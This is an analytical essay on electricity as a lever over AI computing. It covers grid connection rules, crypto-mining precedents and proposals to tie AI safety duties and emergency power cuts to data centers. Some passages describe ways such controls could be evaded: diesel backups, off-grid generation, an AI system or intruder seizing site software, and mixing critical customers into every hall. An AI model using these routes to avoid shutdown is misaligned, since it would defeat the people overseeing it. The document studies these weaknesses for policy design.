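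The weak point in Epoch AI's argument is its reliance on AI companies' ability to pay. An AI company can outbid another customer for a turbine, but it can't always buy a permit or a town's consent. TechSpot reports that Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns that are fighting its data centers. That is less than half a percent of the $220 billion it plans to invest in 2026, so it could afford to offer far more. If such offers usually fail, local opposition could cause longer delays than any equipment shortage.

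### Who is short of what

Power is hardest to get for the largest single sites. Epoch AI estimates that, if trends continue, the biggest training runs could need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, has said that his company can manage a new 1 GW customer, but that 5 GW takes a lot of work and 10 GW is even harder. Even the largest American transmission corridors carry only about 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A developer could split a training run among several sites, and Epoch AI notes that model development already depends less on one huge run in one place. Answering users' questions doesn't need a single giant site.

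Whether power or chips limit a company such as Amazon depends on how far ahead it is planning. More chips don't help at a site that is short of power this month. But Amazon has 44 GW of data centers in development, and when it orders hardware for next year, it can't be sure of getting enough chips for the ones that open on time. It also risks losing power it has already secured. An internal dashboard tracks sites where the utility may require Amazon to use less power, or where Amazon could forfeit its share of the grid's capacity by missing a construction deadline.

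Some projects lack something other than power or chips. Plumbers and electricians are scarce in West Texas, so Amazon is paying to house them near the site for the two or three years until it is finished. Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico that Oracle plans to lease, has run into trouble over a permit for a gas pipeline. The permit is part of securing the project's power supply, but a shortage of electricity isn't causing the holdup.

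AI companies that rent their computing depend on their providers for both power and chips. Anthropic has a $44.6 billion contract with Nscale, a London startup, and can cancel it without penalty if Nscale delivers late. That right protects Anthropic's money, but the company would still have to find the capacity elsewhere, probably when other providers were late too.

### China has the power but not the chips

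China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States, and it generates more than twice as much electricity. The investment bank Macquarie, cited by ruima, estimates that by 2030 China's AI industry will need 1 to 5 percent as much power as the country added in the previous five years. For the United States, the figure is 50 to 70 percent.

China's problem is turning that electricity into computation. American export controls limit its access to the best chips, so its companies rely heavily on domestic ones, which use more power for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its chips, delivers about 1.7 times as much computation as Nvidia's GB200 rack but draws 3.9 times as much power. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much electricity.

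Cheap power makes up for part of this. In designated computing regions, subsidies for data centers that use domestic chips have brought the price of electricity below 0.4 yuan, or about 5.6 cents, per kilowatt-hour. American industrial customers pay about 9.1 cents. Nvidia's rack uses 0.81 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and Huawei's system uses 1.87, so the cost of electricity per operation in China, relative to the United States, is

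(1.87 ÷ 0.81) × (5.6 ÷ 9.1) ≈ 1.42

A Chinese data center with domestic chips and subsidized power thus pays about 42 percent more for the electricity each operation uses. If electricity were 7 percent of its total cost, as at Epoch AI's site, the extra expense would raise that total by only about 3 percent.

Without the subsidy, the gap would be much larger. A mainstream Chinese cloud company pays 8 to 9 billion yuan a year to power a 1 GW data center. If the site draws 1 GW all year, that is 0.9 to 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the subsidized price. At that price, electricity for each operation on Huawei's system would cost more than three times the American level. The subsidy, presumably by design, removes much of the extra cost of choosing domestic chips.

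China could also physically supply the extra power. A Huawei site would need about 2.3 GW to match the computation of a 1 GW site full of GB200 racks. Matching all the AI data centers in the world at the end of 2025 with Huawei chips would take about 70 GW, roughly a sixth of the capacity China added in 2024. Much of that capacity is solar and wind, which produce less than their rated output most of the time, but a country building at this rate could still manage 70 GW.

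Extra power does not increase the number of chips. Huawei's system uses 384 chips to do 1.7 times the work of Nvidia's 72-GPU system, so each Nvidia GPU does the work of about three Huawei chips. Matching the computing power of a site that has 100,000 of those GPUs would take more than 300,000 Huawei chips, and Chinese factories would have to make them without the most advanced manufacturing technology.

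Huawei has since presented larger systems, the Atlas 950 and 960, but did not disclose their energy efficiency. Nvidia has moved to the much more efficient Vera Rubin generation, so Huawei has to improve quickly just to keep the gap from widening. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that even with unlimited power, China's chips were still too few and not good enough for it to overtake the United States in computing capacity.

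## How have governments already used electricity supply to control computing?

Governments already decide which data centers may connect to the grid, set special prices for them, collect data on their energy use and order them to cut it in emergencies. They do so to keep the grid reliable, protect other customers from higher bills and reduce emissions. The rules apply equally to data centers that train AI models and those used for other computing, such as storing photos.

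Cryptocurrency mining is the exception, because several governments have used electricity to restrict it specifically. China's ban shut down a large part of the world's mining within weeks, but much of it resumed abroad or in secret.

### Four kinds of power over data centers

| Power | Place | Threshold | Duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Ireland | Fullest conditions above 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) | Provide generating capacity and new renewable energy | The grid companies, directed by the energy regulator |
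| Permit | Singapore | A national total, at least 200 MW in the latest round | Win a share in a competition that favors green energy | Two government agencies |
| Permit | United States (federal) | 50 MW, at more than 69 kilovolts | Still under negotiation | The federal energy regulator, through grid operators |
| Price | Central Ohio | 25 MW | Pay for most of the power requested, even if unused | The state utility commission |
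| Reporting | European Union | 500 kW of computing equipment | Report energy use, water use and waste heat every year | National governments |
| Cut-off | Texas | New users of high-voltage lines, with further duties above 75 MW | Accept cuts in a grid emergency | The state utility commission, ERCOT and local utilities |

### Permission to connect

Ireland has some of the strictest conditions for connecting data centers to the grid. Data centers used 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2015 and 21 percent in 2023, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) by CRU, the energy regulator. In November 2021, CRU told the grid companies to offer a data center a connection only if this suited the electricity system's needs. CRU denied imposing a moratorium, but *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, a briefing by the law firm William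 Fry, calls the result one in practice.

A new policy replaced that direction in December 2025. It applies only to data centers, as Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes. For data centers above 10 MVA, the criteria include new generation on or near the site that can run on demand, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the site's yearly use, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). The grid companies must also consider whether the local network is short of capacity.

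These conditions are expensive but possible to meet. A site drawing 100 MW on average would need about 290 MW of new wind farms, if the farms averaged 28 percent of their rated output. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) says the policy aims to secure supply, relieve the grid and lower carbon emissions. The requirement for generators serves the first two aims, but it also makes a data center less dependent on the grid. A government would then have less control over the site if it later threatened to disconnect it.

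Singapore limits the total capacity of new data centers. It stopped approving them in 2019, and from 2022 it let companies compete for a share of that capacity. In the first round, the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority gave about 80 MW to four applicants. The latest round offers at least 200 MW, with more available for projects that use new sources of green energy.

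Singapore can choose who builds data centers because it controls a small territory with little spare land or power. But it has no control over Malaysia, and while it held back new sites, developers built heavily in Johor, just across the strait, where they could still serve customers in Singapore.

### Federal rules in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while states regulate retail sales and most decisions about where to build. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider common rules for connecting users above 20 MW, as FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* explains. The questions included whether users that agree to cut their consumption should get faster connection studies, and whether they should pay the full cost of grid upgrades.

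FERC responded in June 2026 by telling grid operators to defend their existing rules or explain how they would change them. Its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Sites that share a connection with a power plant fall under a separate proceeding. The order deals mainly with the utilities and other companies that buy transmission service for data centers, so FERC's control over the data centers is indirect.

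The June orders set no single national standard (Willkie, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). Five regional operators sent FERC different plans in November (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026). PJM proposed studying power plants and large users in a single year-long review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for users that bring their own generation (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

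The grid operator PJM wanted to cut power during shortages to large users, such as data centers, that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, 2026, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left such cuts largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Developers could therefore face different rules in different states.

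### Prices and reporting

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a special tariff for new data centers above 25 MW served by AEP Ohio, the utility around Columbus. For up to 12 years, these data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The tariff was meant to keep other customers from paying for lines built for data centers that might never be built. Requests for power from the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

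Most of the missing 17 GW was probably speculative, because a developer with customers and financing is unlikely to abandon a site over a charge for electricity it expected to use anyway. A tariff of this kind is therefore more useful for identifying developers who intend to build than for stopping them.

The EU's reporting rule covers much smaller sites. Owners of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, about the power draw of four Nvidia NVL72 racks, must report their energy use, water use, waste heat and any services they provide to the grid to a European database each year. The rule serves energy efficiency and climate policy, so owners don't have to report which programs they run or who their customers are.

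### Cutting off the power

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri forced ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to black out millions of homes. In 2025 the state passed a law that makes large electricity users share in such cuts. The law is meant partly to protect households from outages, according to an analysis from the Texas Legislature.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* has two provisions for compulsory power cuts. The first covers customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after 2025. Their utilities must have a plan, and any necessary equipment, for cutting their power when ERCOT orders blackouts. It has no minimum customer size, but it exempts certain critical industrial users and gas facilities.

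The second applies to users above 75 MW with backup generators that can serve at least half of their demand. In an emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order these customers to start their generators or reduce their consumption. Either response relieves the grid, but a data center that starts its generators can keep computing on diesel, so the order is a poor way to stop a computation.

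Alongside the compulsory cuts, ERCOT must run a voluntary program that pays users of at least 75 MW to reduce their demand with 24 hours' notice. None of these provisions gives Texas a general power to disconnect a data center for other reasons. But they do mean that new sites will have the equipment and agreed procedures for cutting their power, which could be used under another law.

The law also requires large users to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and to disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to withdraw the current one. This information goes to the utility, ERCOT and the state commission, and much of it stays confidential. It should help ERCOT remove duplicate requests from its queue, but it doesn't cover what the chips will be used for.

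The law also covers some behind-the-meter power. If a new large user wants to take electricity directly from a power plant that already served the Texas grid on September 1, 2025, ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement once it has all the information. The commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, and if it misses that deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. This review is meant to stop data centers from taking existing plants away from other customers. A developer that builds a new plant for its own site does not need this approval.

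### Moratoria and ballot measures

Local governments have used their control over land to go further than the grid authorities. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers.

New York imposed the first statewide pause on large data centers on July 14, 2026. It lasts up to a year while officials write rules to protect the environment and the grid (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). It covers projects that need more than 50 MW, and more than 12 GW of large projects were seeking connections in the state at the time (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits, so the state did not have to order utilities to refuse customers (Law360, *NY Gov. Signs Data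 Center Moratorium Executive Order*).

Maine almost acted first when its legislature voted to stop permits for data centers above 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April, saying it would hurt a part of the state that needed investment. Supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

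On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it, according to a Ballotpedia tally in Giella's *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

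Over half of the measures were in Ohio. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five other Ohio communities banned all data centers, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). One Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. An AI site of about 11 MW would cost that much, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $8.2 billion for a 200 MW campus.

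Voters rejected data centers mostly for local reasons. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Trapnell also mentions water, noise and land use. A developer that paid for its own power, used little water and built far from houses could answer many of these complaints without changing its AI models.

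### What the votes can and cannot stop

A binding ban can keep a large new data center out of a town regardless of where the site would get its electricity. This is an advantage over controlling the grid connection, because a developer with its own gas turbines can do without the utility but still needs land and permission to build on it.

The 25-megawatt limit would exclude the sites used to train leading models but allow smaller sites. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 25 MW supports about 150 NVL72 racks, or about 10,700 GPUs, which is still enough to answer a great many users' questions.

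Projects that already have approval are harder to stop. Trenton, Ohio, adopted a 25-megawatt limit with about 80 percent of the vote, but the developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data center there. Prologis sued the city nine days later. It argues that it has vested rights, meaning a legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when the city approved it. The city had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, and Prologis had spent more than $42 million.

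The court has not decided yet, but other places already protect projects that applied early. On November 12, planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, unanimously approved a data center under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city tightened them in October. Developers therefore have a reason to apply quickly when a town starts debating a ban.

Courts also decide which questions reach the voters. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously ordered the Trenton vote to go ahead (Kasler, 2026, *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*). Two and a half weeks later, the court kept a Wilmington measure off the ballot because it would have let private citizens sue data centers over zoning violations (Court News Ohio, 2026, *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot*).

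Several of the other measures were only advisory. A local ban also applies only within the town, and the United States has about 19,500 municipalities. A few dozen bans can slow the national buildout and push it toward places with weaker opposition, but they can't stop it. Bans could have more effect if they spread to counties and states with good power connections, since developers can't easily replace those sites.

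### Why cryptocurrency mining is a useful test

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that satisfies a mathematical rule. Their machines make trillions of guesses a second, and about every ten minutes one miner wins newly created bitcoins. The network makes the number harder to find when more machines join and easier when they leave, so new coins are created at about the same rate. A miner earns more by having a larger share of the machines, or by paying less for electricity than its competitors.

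A 2025 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that electricity made up over 80 percent of bitcoin miners' cash operating costs. That figure excludes the cost of the machines, but electricity is a large share of total costs even when they are included. The Antminer S21, a common model, draws about 3.5 kilowatts and sold for roughly $3,500 when new, or $1 per watt, compared with about $24 per watt for AI hardware.

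Running the machine all year at 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the median price in the Cambridge survey, costs

3.5 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.045 ≈ $1,380

With Epoch AI's recovery factor for servers, the yearly charge for the machine is 0.24 × $3,500, or $840. Electricity costs $1.64 for each dollar of hardware cost, compared with 10 cents at an AI site. The two costs would be about equal if the machine lasted only three years, which is possible because newer models quickly make old ones unprofitable.

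Miners are therefore very sensitive to power prices. At the mining income typical of 2025, an S21 earned roughly $120 for each megawatt-hour it used, so its owner would save money by switching it off whenever power cost more than that. In August 2023 the company Riot Platforms received $31.7 million in credits for using less power in Texas, far more than the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. An AI site in the Carnegie model earns about $2,700 per megawatt-hour, so the same prices would barely affect it.

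### Québec's mining tariff

Québec has cheap hydroelectricity, and in 2018 cryptocurrency miners asked for far more than the public utility, Hydro-Québec, could spare. The provincial regulator created a separate customer category for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains," which covers customers with at least 50 kW devoted to mining for payment. In 2019 the regulator reserved 300 MW for new mining projects and allowed Hydro-Québec to interrupt their supply for up to 300 hours a year. Miners who used power without authorization had to pay 15 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, about three times the ordinary rate for large industry.

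Customers have to tell Hydro-Québec what kind of computing they will do. If a customer requests a connection for another purpose and the utility discovers within five years of switching it on that they are mining cryptocurrency, it can charge them different connection costs. Electricity companies rarely distinguish between kinds of computing in this way.

The policy limited mining effectively. By late 2022, miners had taken up only about 30 MW of the 300 MW, and Hydro-Québec asked to suspend allocation of the rest so it could supply other customers. The fall in bitcoin's price that year may also have reduced demand. A charge of 15 cents could make mining unprofitable, but at Epoch AI's model site, tripling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by only about 14 percent.

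A Canadian court has also accepted that a government may refuse power to one kind of computing. In December 2022, British Columbia paused new connections for cryptocurrency miners for 18 months, saying it wanted to keep its hydroelectricity for uses that created more jobs and cut emissions. Conifex, a timber company that planned to host mining, challenged the pause in the province's Supreme Court and lost in 2024.

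### Kazakhstan's power cuts

Bitcoin miners moved into Kazakhstan in 2021 because coal power was cheap there and China was forcing them out. The country's share of global bitcoin mining rose from 8 percent in April to 18 percent in August, according to the Cambridge researchers. National electricity use grew about 8 percent that year, several times the usual rate, and parts of the country had shortages.

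Kazakhstan's grid operator, KEGOC, cut off power to registered cryptocurrency miners from January 24, 2022, until the end of the month. It could do this quickly because it knew where they were. The cuts fell on the companies that had followed the rules, even though the energy ministry had estimated that unregistered miners used about 1,200 MW, twice as much as the registered ones.

Police had to find the unregistered cryptocurrency miners. In March 2022 Kazakhstan's authorities announced that 106 illegal mining sites had closed, some linked to politically connected owners. The country later introduced licenses and generally limited miners to surplus electricity. If a government cuts power only to registered users, it gives users a reason not to register, and it then has to look for those who don't.

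### China's 2021 ban

China had nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining in April 2021. In May, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on mining and trading because of financial risk. Provinces also wanted to meet their energy targets. On June 18, Sichuan gave electricity companies two days to stop supplying 26 suspected mining projects.

In September, national agencies imposed broader controls, prohibiting new mines and telling local governments to phase out existing ones. They also added a surcharge of 0.3 yuan (about 4 cents) per kilowatt-hour to miners' electricity prices and forbade miners from presenting their operations as data centers. Officials had to inspect sites to enforce these rules, because miners could claim to be doing something else.

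The ban removed a lot of mining from China, and the network's total computing rate fell by about half between mid-May and early July. Anyone can estimate this rate from public records of how quickly miners find new blocks. It was back at its old peak by around the end of the year.

The Cambridge data give some idea of where the mining went:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
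| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The August shares overstate how much mining had moved by then. If China's mining had simply stopped and nobody elsewhere had added any machines, the American share would still have risen from 17 to about 31 percent. Total computation had begun to recover, so machines were being turned on elsewhere, but some were new ones that American companies had ordered before the ban.

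The zero for China is also misleading. The Cambridge researchers located miners through internet addresses supplied by mining pools, groups that share their winnings, and those pools covered only part of the industry. China's measured share was zero in July and August and then 22 percent in September. Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity so quickly, so the researchers concluded that many had probably never stopped and had been hiding behind foreign internet connections.

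Mining in China continued for years afterward. In November 2025, Reuters cited the industry tracker Hashrate Index in reporting that the country again had about 14 percent of the world's mining. Cheap surplus electricity in Xinjiang and demand from data center owners with empty space had helped it recover. The national ban was still in force, but some local governments and power producers had little reason to enforce it.

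### Off-grid mines and an abandoned survey

A 2022 New York law barred the state for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil fuel plants that supplied cryptocurrency miners directly rather than through the grid. A government can therefore use pollution rules to restrict on-site generation even if it doesn't control the grid. But legal challenges may delay the restrictions. New York refused in 2022 to renew the air permit of Greenidge, a mine with its own gas plant, and the company kept mining while it challenged the decision.

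Governments can face legal challenges even when they only try to collect data. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) ordered miners to report their electricity use in an emergency survey. Riot and an industry group sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the normal public consultation, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The EIA withdrew it and agreed to destroy the data it had received. Texas passed a law in 2023 that requires large mines to register with the state.

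### How AI differs from mining

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to move and hide than the training of a large AI model. Each mining machine works almost independently and needs only a slow internet connection, so an owner can put a thousand machines in shipping containers or spread them among warehouses. An AI developer that lost its power could ship its chips abroad, but it would still need a suitable building and a large power supply there, because the chips in a large training run have to stay close together.

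That difference is smaller for AI systems already in use. Copies of a finished model can run in many data centers, so a company that loses one site can send its users' requests to another with spare capacity, without moving any hardware. Power and chips are both scarce in late 2026, so the other sites may have little capacity to spare.

AI computing can be harder to identify than cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin mining machines can do almost nothing else, so an inspector who finds them knows what they are for. GPUs could be training a language model, running one for users or simulating the weather. Applying Québec's approach to AI would therefore require a way to check what electricity customers did with general-purpose chips, as well as a new category on the application form.

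Reducing the electricity supply could also have a more lasting effect on AI than on bitcoin. When miners in China switched off, the bitcoin network made its puzzle easier, and the remaining miners went on producing coins at about the same rate. AI has no such adjustment, so if a government closed a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, developers would have a tenth less to use until somebody replaced it.

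Political support is probably the biggest difference between cryptocurrency mining and AI. Officials in China, Québec and British Columbia decided that mining was a poor use of electricity, and they could lose it without much regret. China now subsidizes electricity for AI data centers, and American officials want to connect them to the grid faster. A government might be willing to restrict AI's power supply in an emergency, but it would be giving up something it values far more than bitcoin mining.

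## What AI rules could be attached to electricity supply?

A government could make a large data center's power connection depend on AI safety duties, such as declaring what the site will run and proving that someone can shut it down. Utilities could enforce this rule but couldn't judge whether a site met it, so an AI regulator would have to do that. The proposed AI treaties and the main US bills of late 2026 mostly regulate chips, models and developers, and none of them attaches AI safety duties to power connections.

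The fullest published version of the idea is *There May Be Powerful AI Safety Levers in the Energy Sector* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Its pseudonymous author, Benevolent_Rain, has a background in wind energy. The post presents options to investigate but doesn't recommend a particular law or identify which laws would have to change. For the United States, existing rules suggest some answers to the second question.

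### Declaring what a site is for

A developer asking for a large grid connection would fill out a form declaring who owns and operates the site and who its main customers are. It would say whether the site will train frontier models (the most capable ones), run them for users, or do military work or ordinary cloud computing. It would also describe its emergency shutdown procedures and any backup generators that could keep the chips running after grid power was cut off. The utility would collect the form and pass it to whichever agency oversees AI.

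Requiring electricity customers to answer questions about AI could take only a small legal change. Québec's utility already asks customers whether they plan to mine cryptocurrency, and Texas makes large users disclose duplicate requests for service. A state legislature could add questions about AI to forms like these, but it would probably also need new confidentiality rules before companies handed over customer lists.

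Officials would then have a list of planned AI sites years before they opened. Parts of it would be unreliable, because some developers ask for power before they have any customers. These developers know who owns the project and what generators they want, but can only guess which models will run there in three years, so developers would have to file again shortly before the site opened.

Benevolent_Rain concedes that governments could use disclosure and customer monitoring for surveillance, for censorship or to favor certain companies, and proposes clear thresholds, confidentiality, time limits, logs and later review as safeguards. These would help against a careless agency, but much less against a government that controls the reviewers.

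How much detail operators must report matters more. A filing that names the AI company renting a site reveals little about the people who use its models. But the post also suggests that operators should report high-risk use, and it mentions unusual activity around elections and protests as a possible warning sign. A government could use such reports to watch its opponents, so a connection rule would be safer if it required operators to report only a site's owners, major customers, general purpose and shutdown arrangements.

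### Checking the declaration

Grid operators have no particular ability to judge AI risk, so Benevolent_Rain proposes that an AI or cybersecurity agency review the site, perhaps through outside auditors, and that the utility wait for the agency's certificate before connecting power. Utilities often follow a similar process for new buildings, waiting for an electrical or fire inspector's approval before they connect permanent service.

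This answers the objection about grid operators well, but it leaves the hardest work to the AI agency. An AI inspector would need a standard for safe training sites as clear and detailed as the electrical code a building inspector applies, and nobody has one yet. The inspector could still check simpler things, such as whether the declared owner is the real one and whether the shutdown switch works.

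In the United States, the agency would need legal authority to enter data centers, and the law would have to require utilities to refuse power to data centers without its certificate. Congress would probably have to create both powers. Federal energy regulators rejected most of a grid operator's plan to cut off large users during shortages, partly because it intruded on state authority. A condition about AI safety would be even further from the regulators' usual work.

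An electricity meter couldn't confirm what the chips were doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that classifying chips' work from measurements such as power consumption is "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. They think it could become feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labeled examples for comparison.

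They also describe a more direct method, compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

### Conditions on connecting and expanding

A declaration has more force if the developer can lose something by refusing to make it. The authorities could refuse a connection, approve only part of the requested power, move the application back in the queue, offer only interruptible service, or block a later expansion. Ireland and Singapore already attach energy conditions to data center approvals, and AI duties could be added to those conditions.

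Rewarding developers that follow AI rules might be easier than refusing to connect those that don't. A utility could offer faster connection to developers that accept an AI audit. Many would want this, because in the Carnegie Endowment's model, opening a 100-megawatt site six months late costs its owner $353 million, far more than an audit is likely to cost. The utility would still need its regulator's permission to favor some customers, and other applicants would object to waiting longer for reasons unrelated to the grid.

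Conditions at this stage would apply before anyone had trained a dangerous model at the site. Benevolent_Rain wants the normal process to use standard forms and quickly approve sites whose owners and emergency plans are satisfactory. The aim is to learn about large AI sites and keep some means of intervening, so a rule that delayed every data center by a year would fail by the post's own standards.

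### Reporting after the site opens

A site can become more dangerous without using more electricity, for example if its tenant deploys a new model that is much better at hacking. Operators would therefore report major chip upgrades, new kinds of model, new large customers and extra backup power, and would renew their certificates periodically. American grid reliability rules already provide for self-reports, spot checks and audits, and Europe's annual energy reports could include a few more questions. Using either system to regulate AI would need new legal authority, because the existing rules cover grid reliability and energy use.

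Plans for power cuts could provide some of the same information. Hydro-Québec can reduce a cryptocurrency miner's demand to 5 percent of its recent peak with two hours' notice, and Google has agreed with American utilities to cut up to 1 GW of data center demand at critical times. An operator that promises such cuts has to know which work it can pause. It might list training as easy to pause, public chatbots as harder, and hospital systems as impossible to pause.

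This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, because grid operators already have a reason to ask for plans showing which jobs can stop. But these plans don't identify which jobs are dangerous. A company could list both a weather model and a model trained to break into computers as training that can wait.

### Cutting the power in an emergency

If an AI computing site were helping to carry out a large cyberattack, for example, a security or AI agency could certify the threat and the grid operator could tell the local utility to cut the site's power. Grid operators can already cut demand quickly on a large scale. Texas shed about 20,000 MW at the worst point of its 2021 winter emergency. But grid operators lack the legal authority to do this because of an AI threat, and that authority would need rules on evidence, duration and review.

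The law would also have to bind the data center's operator. Otherwise the site's diesel generators could start automatically and keep the chips running. Benevolent_Rain therefore wants authorities to know where a site's physical breakers are, who can open them and whether the system can restart by itself. Attackers have already targeted similar equipment with malware called TRITON, which was designed to manipulate the systems that safely shut down industrial plants.

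A breaker that a person opens by hand could still work if an AI system or an intruder had taken over the site's software. The best argument for power controls is that they can fail for different reasons than software controls do. However, they would do little about copies of a model already running elsewhere. They could also fail for the same political reasons as other AI rules, since a government that hesitates to order a company to stop might also hesitate to cut its power.

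A data center that runs AI may also serve hospitals or banks. Benevolent_Rain replies that operators should identify critical work in advance, and that the risk of an accidental cut would encourage them to do so. This could work at a site with a single tenant that only trains models. In a shared cloud data center, the landlord may not know what its customers run, and cutting power to one hall could cut off many of those customers. Operators would also have a reason to put a few critical customers in every hall, because that would make officials reluctant to switch any hall off.

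*Ulrik Horn's Shortform* suggests a less open approach, in which governments could require "kill switches" for data centers on grounds of grid health instead of AI safety, and says electricity rules would attract much less public scrutiny than AI laws. Horn also puts electricity at about 25 percent of data center costs, far above the 7 percent in Epoch AI's model but close to the share when power and cooling equipment are included.

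Large data centers can endanger the grid by switching on or off suddenly, so an agency could honestly adopt a rule to protect the grid. But if the agency used that rule to stop an AI model, a company could argue in court that the agency had hidden its real purpose, and the agency would have to make its case during an emergency. Electricity rules for data centers also attract public attention now, as the 41 local ballot measures of November 2026 showed.

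### A 500-megawatt application

Suppose a developer applies to connect a 500-megawatt site under a rule with all five stages. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site can power about 357 MW of computing equipment, or roughly 3,000 NVL72 racks with 214,000 GPUs. The developer plans to open it in blocks of 100 MW.

| Point in the process | What the developer provides | Who checks | What the authorities can withhold |
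|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Owner, intended use, planned generators | Utility checks that the form is complete; AI agency checks the owner | A place in the queue |
| Connection agreement | Main customers, security plan, shutdown plan | AI and cybersecurity agencies | The agreement, or uninterrupted service |
| Before switching on | Number of chips, current customers, shutdown test | Independent auditor | The first 100 MW |
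| Each expansion | New chips, models and customers | AI agency, using the auditor's report | The next 100 MW |
| Normal operation | Yearly report and notice of major changes | Auditor, with spot checks | Further expansion or favorable terms |
| Emergency | Access to the site and its breakers | Security or AI agency certifies the threat | All power, including from generators |

The developer first describes the project as general cloud computing. Two years later it rents the whole site to an AI company that wants to train a frontier model, and must amend its filing. The auditor then tests the shutdown system and finds that the backup generators restore power to the chips within a minute. The AI agency lets the first 100 MW go ahead for ordinary work, but holds back the second 100 MW until the developer fixes the generators.

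The agency's bargaining power grows as the developer spends money. A developer refused at the application stage loses little and can look for another town. Once it has installed all its equipment, an idle site would waste about $225 million a month in capital charges, based on Epoch AI's cost figures. Holding back one 100 MW block would waste a fifth of that, or $45 million a month. The agency could threaten this more believably than closing the whole site over a faulty test.

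Checking the training itself would be much harder. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 rack, 0.81 picojoules per operation, the site's peak speed is

357 million watts ÷ 0.81 × 10^−12 joules per operation ≈ 4.4 × 10^20 operations per second

If training achieves 40 percent of that, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about six and a half days, or just under 2 percent of the site's yearly capacity. To rule out a secret run of that size, an auditor would have to account for more than 98 percent of the site's work over the year. The auditor would need continuous records that the operator couldn't easily falsify, because an annual visit wouldn't be enough.

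### Leaving the grid to avoid the rule

A developer could avoid conditions attached to grid power by generating its own. Even a tripled electricity bill for a year costs less than leaving equipment idle for two months, so a developer that expected the AI review to delay it by more than two months would have good reason to buy turbines, if it could get them.

Benevolent_Rain proposes extending the rule to private generation, fuel supply and backup power. That could close much of the gap, since large gas plants need pollution permits and usually a pipeline. But a rule covering every source of power would in effect require a license to operate a large data center. A legislature willing to pass it could require the license directly and use the utility as one of several ways to enforce it. The legislature could still use megawatts to decide which sites need a license, because a developer has to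 know its power needs before it can build.

A disclosure rule might still be useful even if it covers only data centers on the grid. Filling in a form costs almost nothing compared with buying turbines, so few developers would leave the grid to avoid it. Developers are more likely to leave as the conditions become stricter, which is a reason to attach only quick and predictable ones to the grid connection.

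### Electricity in proposed AI treaties

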